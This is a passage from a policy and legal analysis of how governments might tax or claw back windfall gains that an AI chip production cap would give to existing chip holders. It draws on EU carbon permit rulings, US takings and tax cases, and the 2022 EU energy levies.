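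Companies have objected that they don't set prices this way. De Bruyn and colleagues reply that companies can gain a windfall without doing so. If the least efficient steelmakers must buy some permits and their costs set the market price, every other steelmaker receives the higher price too. This is plausible for products that are similar across producers, and it would apply to computing. A cloud company that ignored the cap when setting its prices could still collect a windfall by matching its competitors' prices.

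### What auctions left behind

The EU changed its rules in 2009, partly to eliminate windfall profits. From 2013 power companies had to buy their permits, mostly at auction, although some eastern countries could still give them a share for free. Industrial companies still receive many free permits, but a levy on the carbon content of imports may gradually make free permits unnecessary.

Auctions recover only the value of the permits. In the table above, they move the coal station from a gain of €13.60 to a loss of €3.40, but the nuclear station keeps its €13.60. An auction of the right to make new AI chips would likewise recover the chipmakers' windfall but not the gain on the 20 million or so existing chips, so a government that wanted a share of that gain would need a second measure.

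### Whether past use creates a right

Most philosophers who write about emissions consider grandfathering unfair. If the atmosphere belongs to everyone, each person might claim an equal share of what it can safely absorb. If responsibility matters, the countries that caused most of the warming should receive less than an equal share, but grandfathering gives them more.

Basing free permits on past emissions can also put companies that cut emissions early at a disadvantage. Suppose two cement works each make a million tonnes a year. One emits 900,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the other has spent money on better kilns and emits 700,000. If the government gives each of them permits for 90 percent of its past emissions, the dirtier works receives 180,000 more, worth €3.6 million at €20 each. Since 2013 the EU has reduced this problem by multiplying each plant's past production by a benchmark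 for its product, based on the most efficient tenth of plants. With a benchmark of 0.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement, both works receive 700,000 permits, and the dirtier one has to buy 200,000 more to cover its emissions.

The best-known defence of giving free permits to past emitters is *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (Bovens, 2011). The philosopher John Locke argued that people could come to own unclaimed land by working on it. In a lecture that year, reported in *Harvesting the flow, without dipping into the stock* (Mevis, 2011), Bovens argued that industrialised countries have a similar claim to emit because they invested in economies that depend on carbon. Bovens accepted Locke's condition that nobody else should be harmed. This severely limits the argument, because emissions harm people once they pass a certain level. The argument is therefore much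 stronger for someone who built a steelworks in 1900 than for someone who built one in 2000.

Knight (2013), in *What is grandfathering?*, takes grandfathering to claim only that past emissions increase a party's entitlement to future ones. This is weaker than saying that emitters should keep everything they had, and it leaves room for other considerations, such as poverty. He thinks the most plausible version is a moderate one justified by its results. One more permit may do more good for a heavy emitter, whose homes and factories all need fuel, than for someone who has learned to live without it. A related argument is that cutting emissions to any given level costs heavy emitters more.

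Schuessler (2017), in *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering*, rejects Bovens's argument and appeals to luck instead. Luck seems relevant to ordinary people, who don't choose to be born in a country where daily life depends on cars and coal, but it gives less support to a company that decided to buy 1,000 chips.

Bovens's argument fits the use of chips better than it fits emissions, because chip owners paid the people who made their chips, whereas nobody paid for the atmosphere. That is a good reason to let owners keep and run their chips, but it does little to justify keeping the windfall. A follower of Locke could correctly say that the cap harms customers and the owner does not, but the same reasoning attributes the gain to the cap rather than to the owner's investment.

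The argument that free permits offset transition costs applies to carbon but hardly to chips. A steelworks built when emissions were free has to pay for them or rebuild once a cap begins, and free permits reduce that cost, much as free quota did for Iceland's boat owners. Owners of chips already running would face no such cost unless a treaty also required a licence to operate a data centre. In that case, owners of existing centres would have a fair claim to free licences, at least for a few years.

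Knight's point about doing the most good could matter when governments decide who may buy new chips. A company with a half-empty data centre could use another thousand chips immediately, while a newcomer might need two years to build a data centre. That could justify giving existing companies some priority, but they could still pay the full price.

Sijm and colleagues note that a main purpose of free permits, in Europe and earlier in the United States, was to win the political support of large emitters. Chip holders should need less persuading, since a cap would make many of them richer even if the state took most of the windfall. Those who expected to lose from limits on training would be harder to persuade.

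### Why Spain could recover the gain

By 2006, the electricity tariffs that the Spanish government set for consumers no longer covered the wholesale cost of power. To reduce the shortfall, the government cut generators' pay by the value of the free permits they had included in their prices. Iberdrola and other generators sued, arguing that a permit was not really free if the state took its value back.

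In *Iberdrola SA* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the directive did not prevent the cut. It agreed that governments could not charge companies for receiving permits, either at the time or later. But the directive did not cover how companies used the permits, so governments were generally free to decide how much of the permits' value consumers should pay. The EU had given permits away to protect companies from a sudden new cost, not to subsidize them, and the directive did not entitle generators to profit from raising their prices. *Absorbing EU ETS windfall profits and the principle of free allowances* (2014), an article about the case, calls it the Court's first decision on windfall profits caused by EU law.

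Two details helped Spain. The cut also applied to nuclear and hydroelectric stations, which had no permits, so it was clearly aimed at the higher electricity price. A generator that sold its free permits instead of using them kept the money, so it still had a good reason to reduce emissions. The judges acknowledged that Spain's formula could make a station pay more after it became cleaner, but they accepted this because the measure weakened the incentive to cut emissions without removing it.

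### Why the Czech gift tax failed

The Czech Republic taxed the permits themselves, charging electricity producers a 32 percent gift tax for 2011 and 2012 on the market value of those they received free. The tax was partly meant to pay for solar power subsidies. ŠKO-Energo, which owed about 20 million koruna, challenged it.

In *ŠKO-Energo s. r. o. v Odvolací finanční ředitelství* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the Czech tax on free permits was a charge for receiving them, and that EU law barred it if it broke the rule that at least 90 percent of permits had to be free. The Czech government argued that it was taking less than 10 percent of the total value of its free permits. The Court replied that the 90 percent referred to the number of permits, not their value, and that each industry had to be considered separately. A country therefore could not justify charging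 electricity producers for most of their permits by giving steelmakers theirs for free.

The Court left the final decision to Czech judges, who struck down the tax that July. Carbon Pulse's *Czech court rules against tax on EU carbon permits* reports that companies could recover up to 7.4 billion koruna, or €273 million. The Czech Constitutional Court had earlier found the same tax lawful, according to the law firm KSB's *Emission Allowances* (2014). The tax therefore failed because of the promise of free permits in EU law, not because of any general Czech rule against taxing windfalls.

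Slovakia tried a different tax in the same years, taking 80 percent of the value of free permits that companies sold or didn't use. In *PPC Power* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the tax because companies would have almost no reason to reduce their emissions if they lost most of the money from selling spare permits.

The table shows the differences for a single permit worth €20. Suppose a coal station can either run and use the permit, earning €16 from higher electricity prices, or stay off and sell it. The table leaves out the station's ordinary profit on electricity and simplifies each country's formula.

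| Rule | Runs and uses the permit | Stays off and sells it | Court's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clawback | €16.00 | €20.00 | – |
| Spain | €0 | €20.00 | Allowed |
| Czech Republic | €9.60 | €13.60 | Barred if it broke the 90% rule |
| Slovakia | €16.00 | €4.00 | Barred |

Spain took the most from an operating power station, yet it was the only one of the three to win. The amount mattered less than what the state charged for. Companies owed the Czech tax of €6.40 per permit whatever they did with the permit, so it didn't discourage them from cutting emissions. It still failed, because the EU had told governments to give the permits away and the tax took back part of their value. Spain instead took the profit that generators made by charging customers for the free permits.

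### Hungary's tax and the newest ruling

In 2023 Hungary imposed a tax of €36 per tonne of emissions on companies that emitted more than 25,000 tonnes a year and received free permits for at least half of their emissions. Nitrogénművek, a fertiliser maker, challenged the tax. In April 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law barred such a tax if it cancelled the benefit of free permits and undermined the aim of keeping European industry competitive. The Court left it to a Hungarian court to check whether this tax did so, but its press release, *A national law which neutralises the compensatory effect of CO2 emission allowances* (2026), says that it appears to.

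The Court also found that the tax removed the incentive to cut emissions. This finding is less convincing, because a company that owes €36 for every tonne it emits has an obvious reason to emit less. The argument about competition is stronger, because the EU gave these companies free permits to keep them from moving abroad, and Hungary singled them out for a tax that might drive them away.

Tamara Ćapeta, the Advocate General who advised the Court, would have allowed a carbon tax on every emitter. Rafalska explains in *Decarbonisation vs competitiveness* that Ćapeta objected to Hungary's tax because it fell only on companies with many free permits. In Ćapeta's view, Hungary's tax undid the protection the permit system was meant to give, whereas Spain's measure corrected a side effect of that system. Hungary had also applied the tax retroactively, so companies had no chance to adjust their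 prices.

The ruling may be expensive for Hungary. The oil company MOL asked for a refund, and the tax authority refused. ChemXplore's *MOL Group launches court challenge to Hungary CO2 quota tax* puts the disputed amount at 126 billion forints, or about $395 million, including interest.

### What a chip treaty should promise

These judgments interpret one European directive and would not bind a court reading a chip treaty. But the EU would probably implement such a treaty through its own laws, and the same judges would then have to decide what the treaty's promises meant.

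Suppose a treaty says only that holders may keep and use their existing chips free of charge, and the cap adds $7,000 a year to what a firm earns from each of its 1,000 chips. One country charges companies $5,600 a year for each chip they own. Another takes 80 percent of any rent above the level expected without the cap. The firm would owe $5.6 million a year under either rule, but the first resembles the Czech gift tax and the second resembles Spain's cut. A court that followed the European cases might allow only the second.

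Spain's method would be hard to copy exactly, because its generators sold their electricity in a market with a single public price, whereas many AI developers use their own chips and receive no rent. Officials could charge those developers a yearly fee per chip based on market rents. This kind of charge is the most likely to conflict with a promise of free use, so the treaty should explicitly permit it. A workable clause might say that holders can run existing chips without buying a permit, but that governments may tax any value the cap gives those chips.

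The treaty should also state why it lets holders keep their chips. The Court allowed Spain's measure partly because the EU had meant free permits to protect companies from a new cost, not to enrich them. If negotiators write that grandfathering exists to keep hospitals, businesses and public services running, a company will find it harder to argue that the treaty also guaranteed its windfall.

A charge must not undermine any incentive the treaty creates. Governments might, for example, give owners the right to buy one new chip for every two old ones they scrap, and let them sell that right. If a country then took 80 percent of the sale price, as Slovakia did with permits, few owners would scrap chips they didn't plan to replace themselves.

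By 2023, EU rules specified in detail which companies received free permits and how many, leaving governments little room to take the benefit away. Hungary's experience suggests that negotiators who set equally detailed rules for existing chips should decide at the same time who may tax the windfall and at what minimum rate. Otherwise, the first country to try may spend years in court and have to refund the tax.

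## Gold and silver in 1933–34 and what US law allows

In an American court, a dispute over chip windfalls would depend more on the Constitution than on the wording of a treaty. The Constitution limits what the government may take from owners without paying, and how Congress may tax them. Both limits came up in the 1930s, when the federal government raised the prices of gold and silver that private people already held. It made owners hand over their gold at the old price before raising it, and it taxed away half of the profit on silver. The Supreme Court let both measures stand.

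### Gold at $20.67, then $35

For about a century, the official price of gold had been $20.67 an ounce. In the banking crisis of March 1933, Congress authorised the Treasury to call in privately held gold coin, bullion and gold certificates, which were banknotes payable in gold coin. Owners received the same number of dollars in ordinary money. The last deadline for handing over gold was 17 January 1934, and two weeks later President Franklin Roosevelt raised the price to $35 an ounce. This made the government's gold worth 69 percent more, a gain of about $2.8 billion, and the people who had surrendered gold got none of it.

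On the day of the deadline, a man named Nortz presented certificates for $106,300 and demanded gold coin. The Treasury gave him paper money instead, and he sued for another $64,334, claiming that gold was already worth $33.43 an ounce. In *Nortz v. United States* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him 5–4. Chief Justice Hughes reasoned that if the Treasury had paid Nortz in coin, he would have had to hand it back for the same number of paper dollars. He had no licence to hold gold and could not lawfully sell it at home or abroad, and the government had not yet devalued the dollar. The Court concluded that Nortz had suffered no loss, and it did not decide whether the surrender was a taking.

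Nortz's lawyers had a good reply based on the First World War, when the government commandeered the whole output of many factories. They asked whether it could have paid whatever it liked because nobody else could lawfully buy the goods. They added that the government was paying $34.45 an ounce for newly mined gold on the day Nortz gave up his certificates. If a ban on sales fixes the price, a government can take anything cheaply by banning its sale first. McReynolds, writing for the four dissenters, called the result "confiscation of property rights".

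The majority was openly unsympathetic to holders who wanted the gain. In a companion case about a government bond payable in gold, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress could not break the government's promise, but it awarded the bondholder nothing because he had shown no real loss. Paying him the extra money he wanted would have been "an unjustified enrichment".

*Nortz* would be a weak precedent for taking chips, because it rests on Congress's power over money and chips aren't money. The order of events, with the government buying before the price rose, is more useful. Suppose the government bought the firm's 1,000 chips the day before a cap began, when they were a year old and worth $25,000 each. It would pay the full market price of $25 million, and the firm would get no windfall. But a government that negotiates a treaty for months can't surprise anyone, and buying the world's 20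 million or so frontier chips at that price would cost $500 billion.

### Half the profit on silver

The Silver Purchase Act of 19 June 1934 committed the government to buying large amounts of silver, so anyone who already held some stood to gain. The Act taxed the profit from each sale, after costs, at 50 percent, and applied to sales as far back as 15 May. A trader named Hudson bought contracts for 500,000 ounces on 3 May and sold them on 23 and 29 May for a profit of $8,621.96. He owed half of that profit in tax, even though he sold before the Act became law.

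The Court of Claims, which heard claims for money against the federal government, sided with him in *Hudson v. United States*. It called the tax novel and extraordinary, and thought its real purpose was to stop legal trades. The Supreme Court reversed without a recorded dissent in *United States v. Hudson* (1937). Congress had long backdated income taxes by short periods, and this was a special kind of income tax, since a trader who made no profit owed nothing. Hudson had also had some warning, because Roosevelt had asked for the tax on 22 May, the day before Hudson's first sale, after months of public pressure for silver purchases.

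Justice Van Devanter wrote that opinion, upholding a tax that took half of a silver trader's profit, even though two years earlier he had joined McReynolds's dissent in the gold cases and thought that surrendering gold at the old price was confiscation. American law still restricts taxes much less than takings, which matters a great deal for the choice of clawback.

An exact copy of the silver tax, though, would leave most of a chip windfall untaxed. If the firm bought its chips for $30,000 each and sold them for $36,000 each, it would owe $3 million, or 14 percent of its $21 million windfall. It would owe nothing if it kept running the chips instead of selling them.

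### Would a forced purchase cost $15 million or $36 million?

A government that wanted the firm's chips after the cap began could take them if it paid just compensation. This is normally the market value on the day of the taking, which would be $36 million. At that price the purchase would not recover the windfall, because taxpayers would pay it to the firm. The purchase would recover the windfall only if a court left out the value that the cap added and awarded $15 million. For two million chips, the difference between the two prices would be $42 billion.

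*United States v. Cors* (1949) seems to be the case that helps the government most. Cors bought a worn-out tugboat from the Coast Guard in March 1942 for $2,875 and spent about $5,700 on repairs, not counting his own labour. That October the government requisitioned it to heat fuel oil for warships. By then it would have sold for $15,500, including $5,000 from the wartime rise in prices. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay any increase in price that its own urgent demand had created. Justice Douglas called this increase "hold-up value" and said it would be unfair to make the government pay for it.

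The Court of Claims applied the principle narrowly in *Cors v. United States*, when the case returned to it in 1951. The government had acquired only 41 of the 525 tugs in New York harbour, and only four of the 80 that did the same work as Cors's. Prices had risen almost entirely because the harbour was so busy. The government's war effort had caused much of that traffic, but the judges still refused to deduct gains from a general boom. They awarded Cors the full $15,500. Chief Judge Jones would have deducted $1,500, arguing that courts also put a figure on pain and suffering without an exact measure.

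*Cors* therefore applies to value that comes from government buying. Under a chip cap, the government might buy nothing, and the price would rise because hospitals, developers and cloud companies would be competing for a limited supply. Justice Frankfurter's dissent in *Cors* fits that situation well. He wrote that even where earlier requisitions had made tugs scarce, the higher price reflected what tug operators needed, and any buyer would have had to pay it. Unlike a busy harbour, a cap would have a large effect on prices. That would make the deduction worth arguing about, but the demand would still be private.

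Frankfurter also quoted an exchange from a 1943 hearing on payments for ships. Judge Learned Hand asked a lawyer for the owners whether a society that sees a shortage coming must either seize the goods at once or let their holders profit from everyone else's need. He asked whether it could instead leave the goods with their owners and give notice that there would be no more "scarcity profit." Hand added that the Constitution might protect that kind of profit, but declined to say whether it did. Chip holders and governments would face almost the same question under a production cap.

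#### Pepper, grazing permits and raisins

The pepper in *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp* (1950) is a closer parallel to chips than the tugs are. In 1944 the War Department requisitioned about 760,000 pounds of black pepper from a company that had been stockpiling it since 1933. The legal maximum price was 6.63 cents a pound. The company wanted 22 cents, and the Court of Claims awarded 15, partly for what the company could have earned by waiting until price controls ended. The U.S. Supreme Court cut the award to the maximum price. The majority reasoned that most owners could not have got more, that future prices were guesswork, and that paying extra would have rewarded people for holding back goods the country needed in a war.

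Government policy had helped make the pepper scarce, much as a cap would for chips. Frankfurter, dissenting in part, described how the government had forbidden imports of expensive Indian pepper while the Japanese invasion cut off other supplies. The country's stock shrank from at least 78 million pounds until importers held only about 28 million, of which this company had 17 million. The company still received nothing for the scarcity. Its cost of 12.7 cents a pound did not entitle it to more, because just compensation depends on what property is worth, not on what its owner paid. By the same rule, the firm with 1,000 chips could not demand its original $30 million.

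Congress could try to use this decision by setting a maximum price of $15,000 for a three-year-old chip on the day the cap begins. The price would have to be generally fair and apply to every sale, not only to sales to the government. Owners could answer that the decision depended on a wartime economy and on goods that companies held for sale, while they bought their chips to use. If the firm sold its chips at the maximum price, the buyer would get the windfall, so the government would need a way to decide which buyers should receive it.

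The most sweeping argument for paying $15 million is that the government could lift a chip cap at any time and destroy the scarcity value without owing compensation, so it shouldn't have to pay for that value when it buys the chips. The argument is by analogy to *United States v. Fuller* (1973), in which the government condemned 920 acres owned by Arizona ranchers. The ranchers also held permits to graze cattle on 31,461 acres of federal land, which made their own land more valuable. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government owed nothing for the added value, because the permits were revocable and the law behind them created no property rights. In 1956 the Court had similarly refused to count the value of water power when the government took land beside a river whose flow it controlled.

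Owners would reply that the government owned the grazing land but doesn't own the shortage of chips. Almost all property is worth more or less because of some law that could change. If the argument had no limit, the government could take a plot in the middle of a city and pay only the price of farmland, because it could have forbidden building there. The justices in *Fuller* recognised that the principle needed limits, and on the same day they ruled for an owner in another case. According to *United States v. Fuller*, a law journal article on the two decisions, the justices held that a tenant whose lease the government took should be paid for its buildings over their whole useful life, even if the lease would have ended sooner.

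*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) helps owners even more. It concerned a government programme that limited the supply of raisins to keep prices up. Growers had to set aside part of their crop, 47 percent in 2002–03, for a committee to sell abroad, give away or otherwise keep off the open market. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them the market value of the missing raisins, about $484,000, plus a penalty of more than $200,000. The Supreme Court held that the programme took the growers' property. The government argued that compensation should depend on what the raisins would have been worth without the programme, the same baseline that would give the firm $15 million instead of $36 million. Chief Justice Roberts replied that the government had cited no support for such a hypothetical approach, and he used the market value. Three justices would have let a lower court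 consider how much the programme had benefited the Hornes.

The most recent ruling on just compensation leaves this position largely unchanged. In *Pung v. Isabella County* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a family whose home the county had auctioned for unpaid taxes could claim only what was left of the auction price, not the home's market value. But the Court also confirmed that market value is still the default when the government takes property for public use. The law blog Inverse Condemnation (2026), whose writers represented the family, stressed that the new rule covers only tax sales. Somin (2026), in *Fair Market Value Compensation for Takings is Often too Little*, objected that even market value often fails to compensate owners fully.

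Somin's complaint would be serious for an owner who received only $15 million. Without the cap, the firm could sell its chips for that sum and buy the same number again, but under the cap $15 million would buy only 416. A forced purchase at the no-cap price would therefore leave the firm much worse off than if there had never been a cap, because it would lose chips it could not afford to replace.

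The government could improve its chances if Congress put the cap and the purchase of existing chips in the same law, because it could then argue that both belong to one project. When the government announces a new railway line, owners along the route cannot claim the price rise caused by the likely purchase of their land. A neighbour whose land was outside the original plan does get the increase if officials extend the plan later, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Fuller*. If Congress passed the cap in 2028 and decided on the purchase only in 2030, the firm would be in the neighbour's position, and a court would probably award something close to $36 million.

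### How far back a tax can reach

A tax avoids the question of just compensation because courts do not normally treat a tax as a taking. The main limit on backdating a tax is the Fifth Amendment's due process guarantee, and the leading case is *United States v. Carlton* (1994). Jerry Carlton was handling the estate of a woman who had died in September 1985. A new law let estates deduct half the proceeds when they sold a company's shares to its employees' stock plan. Carlton bought $11.2 million of shares in the telephone company MCI and sold them to its plan two days later. The estate lost about $630,000 on the shares, but the deduction saved it $2.5 million in tax. Congress had never meant the deduction to cover shares bought after a person's death. In December 1987 it closed the loophole and backdated the change to October 1986.

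Carlton had plainly relied on the law as written and lost money by doing so, but the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him. A retroactive tax needs only a legitimate purpose and a rational way of pursuing it, and the Court thought it reasonable to correct a mistake promptly and reach back a little over a year. Justice Blackmun wrote that "tax legislation is not a promise." Justice O'Connor agreed with the result but, writing only for herself, said she would have serious doubts about a tax that reached back further than the year before the legislative session that passed it. Some state courts have since accepted periods of several years.

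If a cap began in January 2028, a tax that Congress passed that November on chip rents since January would therefore look fairly safe legally. A tax passed in 2031 on rents from 2028 would be legally risky. But Congress could tax rents from 2031 onwards without backdating, even on chips that firms had bought years before. Delay would still lose revenue, because a chip that was three years old in 2028 would probably be scrap by 2031.

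Owners would rather cite *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998). A 1992 law made companies that had once employed coal miners pay for the miners' health care in retirement. Eastern Enterprises had left coal mining to a subsidiary in 1965 and later sold that business, but it faced a bill of between $50 million and $100 million. Five justices held the law unconstitutional as applied to Eastern. Four of them considered it a taking of Eastern's property. The fifth, Justice Kennedy, thought it violated due process because it imposed liability for conduct so far in the past, but he did not consider it a taking, since it required Eastern to pay money without affecting any particular asset. The four dissenters shared his view of the takings question, so a majority rejected the takings argument even though Eastern won.

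An owner could argue that a chip tax resembles that law because it would put a heavy, unexpected charge on a small group that did not cause the problem. The comparison is strained, because Eastern had to pay for promises and working conditions from decades earlier, while a chip holder would pay out of a gain it was still receiving. The argument would be much stronger if the tax exceeded the gain, as a flat charge on each chip could after a slump, because the tax would then be hard to describe as recovering a windfall.

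### Why an unsold chip is harder to tax

The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. The Sixteenth Amendment of 1913 lifted that rule for taxes on income. It is uncertain whether an unrealised gain, the rise in value of something its owner hasn't sold, counts as income. If it doesn't, Congress would probably have to divide a tax on the firm's $21 million windfall among the states by population.

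Apportioning a chip tax among the states by population would produce absurd results. If Congress wanted to raise $10 billion, two states that each had a tenth of the national population would each owe $1 billion, even if one had far fewer chips and its owners therefore had to pay much more per chip.

| | State with many chips | State with few chips |
|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 10% | 10% |
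| Tax owed | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| AI chips in the state | 500,000 | 10,000 |
| Tax per chip | $2,000 | $100,000 |

In the second state, the tax would be nearly three times what a $36,000 chip was worth. The Supreme Court noticed the same difficulty in 1796, when it upheld a federal tax on carriages in *Hylton v. United States*. Justice Chase pointed out that if Congress had to apportion the tax, a carriage owner in one state could pay ten times as much as an owner in another. The justices concluded that the carriage tax was not a direct tax.

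Justice Kavanaugh's opinion for the Court in *Moore v. United States* (2024) expressly left open whether Congress could tax a rise in the value of property that the owner has not sold. Charles and Kathleen Moore had invested $40,000 in an Indian company that made tools for farmers. The company reinvested its profits instead of paying them out, and in 2017 Congress taxed American shareholders on such profits. The Moores owed about $15,000 on money they had never received. The Court upheld the tax by seven votes to two because the company itself had earned the income and Congress could tax the shareholders on their share of it. Four justices indicated that Congress could not tax a mere rise in value without apportionment.

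A chip that rises in price while its owner holds it in a data centre looks like the case that Kavanaugh left open. Supporters of a tax could argue that the owner is richer in every practical sense and could borrow against the gain. Owners would answer that a gain on paper gives them no cash to pay the tax, and that another slump like the one in November 2026 may wipe it out.

Taxing gains when owners sell their chips would avoid that dispute. But an income tax like the one on silver applies only to profit over the purchase price, so a firm that sold its chips at a loss would owe nothing, no matter how much the cap had raised the sale price.

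Congress would do better to call the charge an excise, which is a tax on an activity such as selling, renting out or using something. An excise does not need apportionment. It must apply at the same rate throughout the country, which was the issue when the oil industry lost *Ptasynski*, and the tax on CFC stocks was an excise too. A tax on rental income is the easiest to defend, since the owner has actually received the money. For firms that use their own chips, Congress could charge for each hour of operation. If a chip runs 80 percent of the time, it works 7,008 hours a year. To take 80 percent of the $7,000 that the cap adds each year, the charge would be

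80% × $7,000 ÷ 7,008 hours = $0.80 an hour

Owners would argue that an hourly charge on running chips is really a property tax, because a chip has no purpose except to run. This argument has some force. Since 1895 the Court has treated a tax on merely owning personal property as a direct tax, and a yearly fee on every chip in a building would come close to one. An hourly charge is safer because owners would owe nothing for chips that are switched off. The Court has also upheld a tax on carriages, even though they had no purpose except to travel.

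### Collecting an unpaid chip tax

*Pung* would matter to a firm that could not or would not pay. The Pung family owed $2,241.93 in property tax. The county sold their home, which it had assessed at $194,400, at auction for $76,008, and the buyer later resold it for $195,000. The family could claim only the $73,766 left from the auction after the tax. The justices thought this fair because owners can usually avoid such a sale by borrowing or selling the property themselves.

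If the firm owed $10 million and officials auctioned all 1,000 chips for $20,000 each, the firm would get back $10 million for chips that had been worth $36 million. It would have a good objection that selling half the chips would have covered the debt. In an 1879 Massachusetts case that the justices discussed, a sheriff sold nine of a taxpayer's cows when seven would have been enough, and he had to pay full market value for the other two. The justices did not need to decide whether such a rule still applies, because the Pungs had only one house. If the rule does apply, the firm would receive $18 million for its other 500 chips instead of $10 million.

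### What happened in California

The apportionment rule binds Congress but not the states, so a state could in principle tax the value of chips directly. In November 2026, Californians voted on a broader wealth tax, Proposition 40, which would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 percent on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, mostly to pay for health care. Voters rejected it after opponents raised about ten times as much money as supporters, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). The supporters may try again in 2028.

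Voters also approved Proposition 42, which will make another attempt harder. It prohibits new taxes on personal property, including business holdings and financial assets (Yu, Hwang and Kuang 2026, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*). Lawyers use "personal property" for almost anything that isn't land or buildings, so the ban could well cover a state tax on AI chips, but it would not affect a federal tax.

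Even where state law allowed it, a chip tax in one state might not raise much revenue for long, because owners could move their chips elsewhere. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, started cutting ties with California before anyone had voted on Proposition 40. A few racks of chips would be much easier to move to Nevada than a billionaire's household, though not every data centre there would have the power to run them.

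### Making owners pay to keep their chips running

The government might avoid both a purchase and a tax by requiring every owner to hold an operating permit and demanding something in return for it. It could make the firm give a tenth of its chips to a public pool for startups, or pay $7,000 a year for each chip it keeps.

The government's demand for chips would conflict directly with *Horne*. In that case, the government argued that the raisin programme took nothing, because farmers who disliked it could grow something else. The Court replied that selling ordinary produce is not a special favour that the government may grant in exchange for a share of the crop. Using a chip the firm already owns does not seem to be a special favour either.

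In *Horne*, the government had one helpful precedent, a 1984 decision that let regulators require pesticide companies to disclose safety data in exchange for permission to sell their products. Roberts rejected the comparison, writing that raisins are a healthy snack. A government could reasonably argue that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips is more like a pesticide. But the condition in the pesticide case concerned the product's danger. By that logic, a regulator could demand records of what the firm's chips were computing, but could not make it give a tenth of those chips to startups, because that would not make the rest safer.

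Separate limits apply when a government demands money in exchange for a building permit. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), a Florida landowner wanted to build on part of his property, which included wetlands. Officials would allow the project only if he made it much smaller or paid for work on public wetlands miles away. The Court held by five votes to four that such a demand must have a real connection to the harm the project would do and be roughly proportionate to it. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), a man who wanted to put a prefabricated house on his land had to pay $23,420 towards local roads. The Court held unanimously that the fee was not exempt from this kind of scrutiny just because the county's legislature had set it. It did not decide how closely a fee charged on a whole class of houses must match the effect of each one.

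Measured this way, a permit fee for chips could cover the cost of regulating them but not much more. If inspections cost $500 a year for each chip, a $500 fee would be easy to justify. A $7,000 fee would be fourteen times the cost and would reflect the owner's gain rather than any harm the chip did. The government could answer that both cases were about permits to build on land, and that no rule yet extends them to machines. That argument might succeed, but the government would have little reason to risk it. The majority in *Koontz* also repeated that taxes are not takings, so Congress could collect the same $7,000 more safely as an excise separate from the permit. Justice Kagan complained in her dissent that the majority had not explained how to tell a tax from an unlawful demand for money. Her complaint seems fair, and a careful Congress would put the tax and the permit fee in separate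 parts of the law.

Some rules would only restrict what owners could do with their chips, without taking chips or money. Courts mostly judge such restrictions by a test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), which considers how much the rule costs the owner, how far it upsets reasonable expectations behind the investment, and what kind of government action it is. The owners of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than fifty storeys on top of it, and the city refused because the station was a landmark. The owners lost, partly because they could still earn a reasonable return from the station. They could also transfer some of their unused building rights to nearby sites, which the Court counted against their loss. Owners do sometimes win such cases. Law360's *High Court Won't Hear Florida Takings Case* reports that the Supreme Court recently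 left in place a ruling that a city in the Florida Keys owed landowners money for its increasingly strict zoning.

The transferred building rights suggest that a chip windfall could protect the government from claims for compensation. Suppose a treaty's ban on large training runs takes $10,000 off the value of each of a firm's chips, while the cap adds $21,000. Each chip is then worth $26,000, compared with $15,000 without the treaty. A firm that gained $11,000 per chip would struggle to convince a court that the treaty as a whole had harmed it. If the government took back the full $21,000, each chip would be worth only $5,000 to the firm, which would then have a serious claim for compensation. Taxing no more than $11,000 per chip would avoid that.

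## Europe's energy levies of 2022 and what European law allows

American courts pay close attention to what kind of charge a government imposes, while European courts give more weight to how heavy the charge is and whether the owner had fair warning. European courts have been considering these last two questions since October 2022, when the European Union required its member states to recover part of what energy companies were earning from the war in Ukraine.

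### Two levies for one crisis

Gas deliveries to Europe fell sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and gas prices rose. Because gas-fired power stations often set the price of all electricity, wind farms and nuclear plants began earning far more, as nuclear plants had when carbon permits raised electricity prices.

Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/1854* (2022) created two temporary measures. One was a "solidarity contribution" from companies that earned at least three-quarters of their turnover from extracting oil, gas or coal, or from refining. They owed it on their profits in 2022, 2023 or both, as each country chose, and paid their ordinary taxes as well:

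levy = at least 33% × (taxable profit − 120% × average taxable profit in 2018–21)

A hypothetical company that averaged €100 million in those four years and made €300 million in 2022 would owe 33 percent of €180 million, or €59.4 million. The base years include 2020, when the pandemic sharply reduced demand for fuel. If the company lost €50 million that year and made €150 million in each of the other three, its average would be €100 million. Without 2020, its average would be €150 million and the levy €39.6 million, so €19.8 million of the original levy would be due to the pandemic loss rather than the war.

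The second measure let some electricity producers keep no more than €180 per megawatt-hour. It covered wind, solar, nuclear and lignite, among others, but not stations that burned gas or hard coal, whose costs had risen too. A wind farm that sold power for €300 per megawatt-hour had to give up €120, although a government could let it keep a tenth of that €120. Governments had to use the proceeds to help electricity customers.

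The Council picked €180 because investors had expected average prices at peak hours to stay below that level. It wanted to leave a margin above anything they could reasonably have counted on, so the baseline is much more generous than an estimate of prices without the war. The firm with 1,000 chips earns $12 million a year after running costs under the production cap, compared with $5 million without it. If a reasonable buyer might have hoped for $8 million in a good year, the European approach would tax only the $4 million above that and leave the other $3 million of the yearly windfall untaxed.

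The cap also applied only to money producers had received. A wind farm that had sold its power years ahead at €60 gained nothing from the crisis and owed nothing. A cloud company that had leased out its chips at a fixed rate before a production cap should be treated the same way.

Before anyone had paid the solidarity contribution, the European Commission forecast that it would raise €25 billion, according to S&P Global (2022). The amounts recovered from electricity could be much smaller than the public argument suggested. Germany's revenue cap transferred only about €750 million from producers to customers, mainly because prices had fallen sharply by the time it began.

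### Britain's tax on privatised utilities

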